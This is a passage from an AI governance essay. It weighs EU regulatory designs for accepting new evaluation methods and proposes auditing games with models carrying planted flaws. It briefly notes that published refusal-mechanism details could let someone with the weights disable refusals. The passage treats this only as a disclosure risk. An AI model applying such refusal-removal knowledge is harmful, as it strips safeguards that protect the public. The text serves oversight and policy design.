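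Reproducing a developer's result mainly shows that the code works as described, so it would be useful to add an auditing game in which the verifier applies the developer's methods to a mix of models with and without planted problems. This would measure the detection and false-alarm rates that a regulator needs.

Publishing details of how a model refuses dangerous requests could help someone with access to the weights disable the refusal. Seth and Sankarapu leave the rules on publication open. A verifier might publish the floors, scores and failures but give only the regulator the exact location of the parts of the model involved in refusal.

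### Choosing between the designs

The ratings in this table are judgments about how each design would probably work with the methods available in 2026.

| Design | Openness to new methods | Can outsiders check the evidence? | Cost | Expertise the regulator needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence clause | High, if somebody has measured the test it would replace | Partly; they need error rates for both methods | Moderate for the developer, low for the regulator until it challenges a substitution | High, for each substitution |
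| Qualification | Low until approval, then high for that use | Yes, if the regulator publishes the validation evidence | High at first, lower for each later use | High, but concentrated in a few decisions |
| Add-only rule | High for warnings, none for reassurance | Partly; accepted methods can follow up a warning | Low, apart from the work caused by false alarms | Moderate |
| Submission without prejudice | Very high | Usually not, unless the regulator publishes results | Low | Moderate; mainly research staff |
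| Safety case | Very high | Depends on how much the developer discloses | High for every model | Very high, for every model |

A legislator who thinks internal audits are too immature to count could still adopt submission without prejudice. That option gives an audit no credit, leaves every required test in place, and lets the regulator collect the error rates that would justify a different decision later. The same legislator could also adopt an add-only rule, as long as the regulator investigates a flag further instead of automatically blocking the release.

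People who worry that mandated tests will crowd out newer evidence would want more, because neither design rewards a developer for a sound audit. Qualification could provide that reward, but only if it is much faster than the FDA's program. The AI Office could make this more likely by setting short deadlines, starting with modest uses such as selecting transcripts, and paying for shared sets of models with and without planted flaws. Public funding would also reduce how much one company has to pay for evidence that its competitors can use.

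An equivalence clause would be most useful after qualification, when regulators know the error rates of both the old test and the new method. If regulators adopted it earlier, developers would have to argue that two methods of unknown quality are equally good.

A safety-case duty need not wait for any of this, because developers can use whatever evidence they have and narrow their claims to fit. But an understaffed regulator might accept long, confident documents that it had no time to challenge. The EU could limit that risk by starting with the few models that developers can no longer argue are incapable of severe harm. For those models, it could require an internal audit as part of the safety case without requiring a clean result. Developers would then have no reason to avoid looking for problems, and the AI Office could investigate any flags and treat a clean audit as only modest reassurance.
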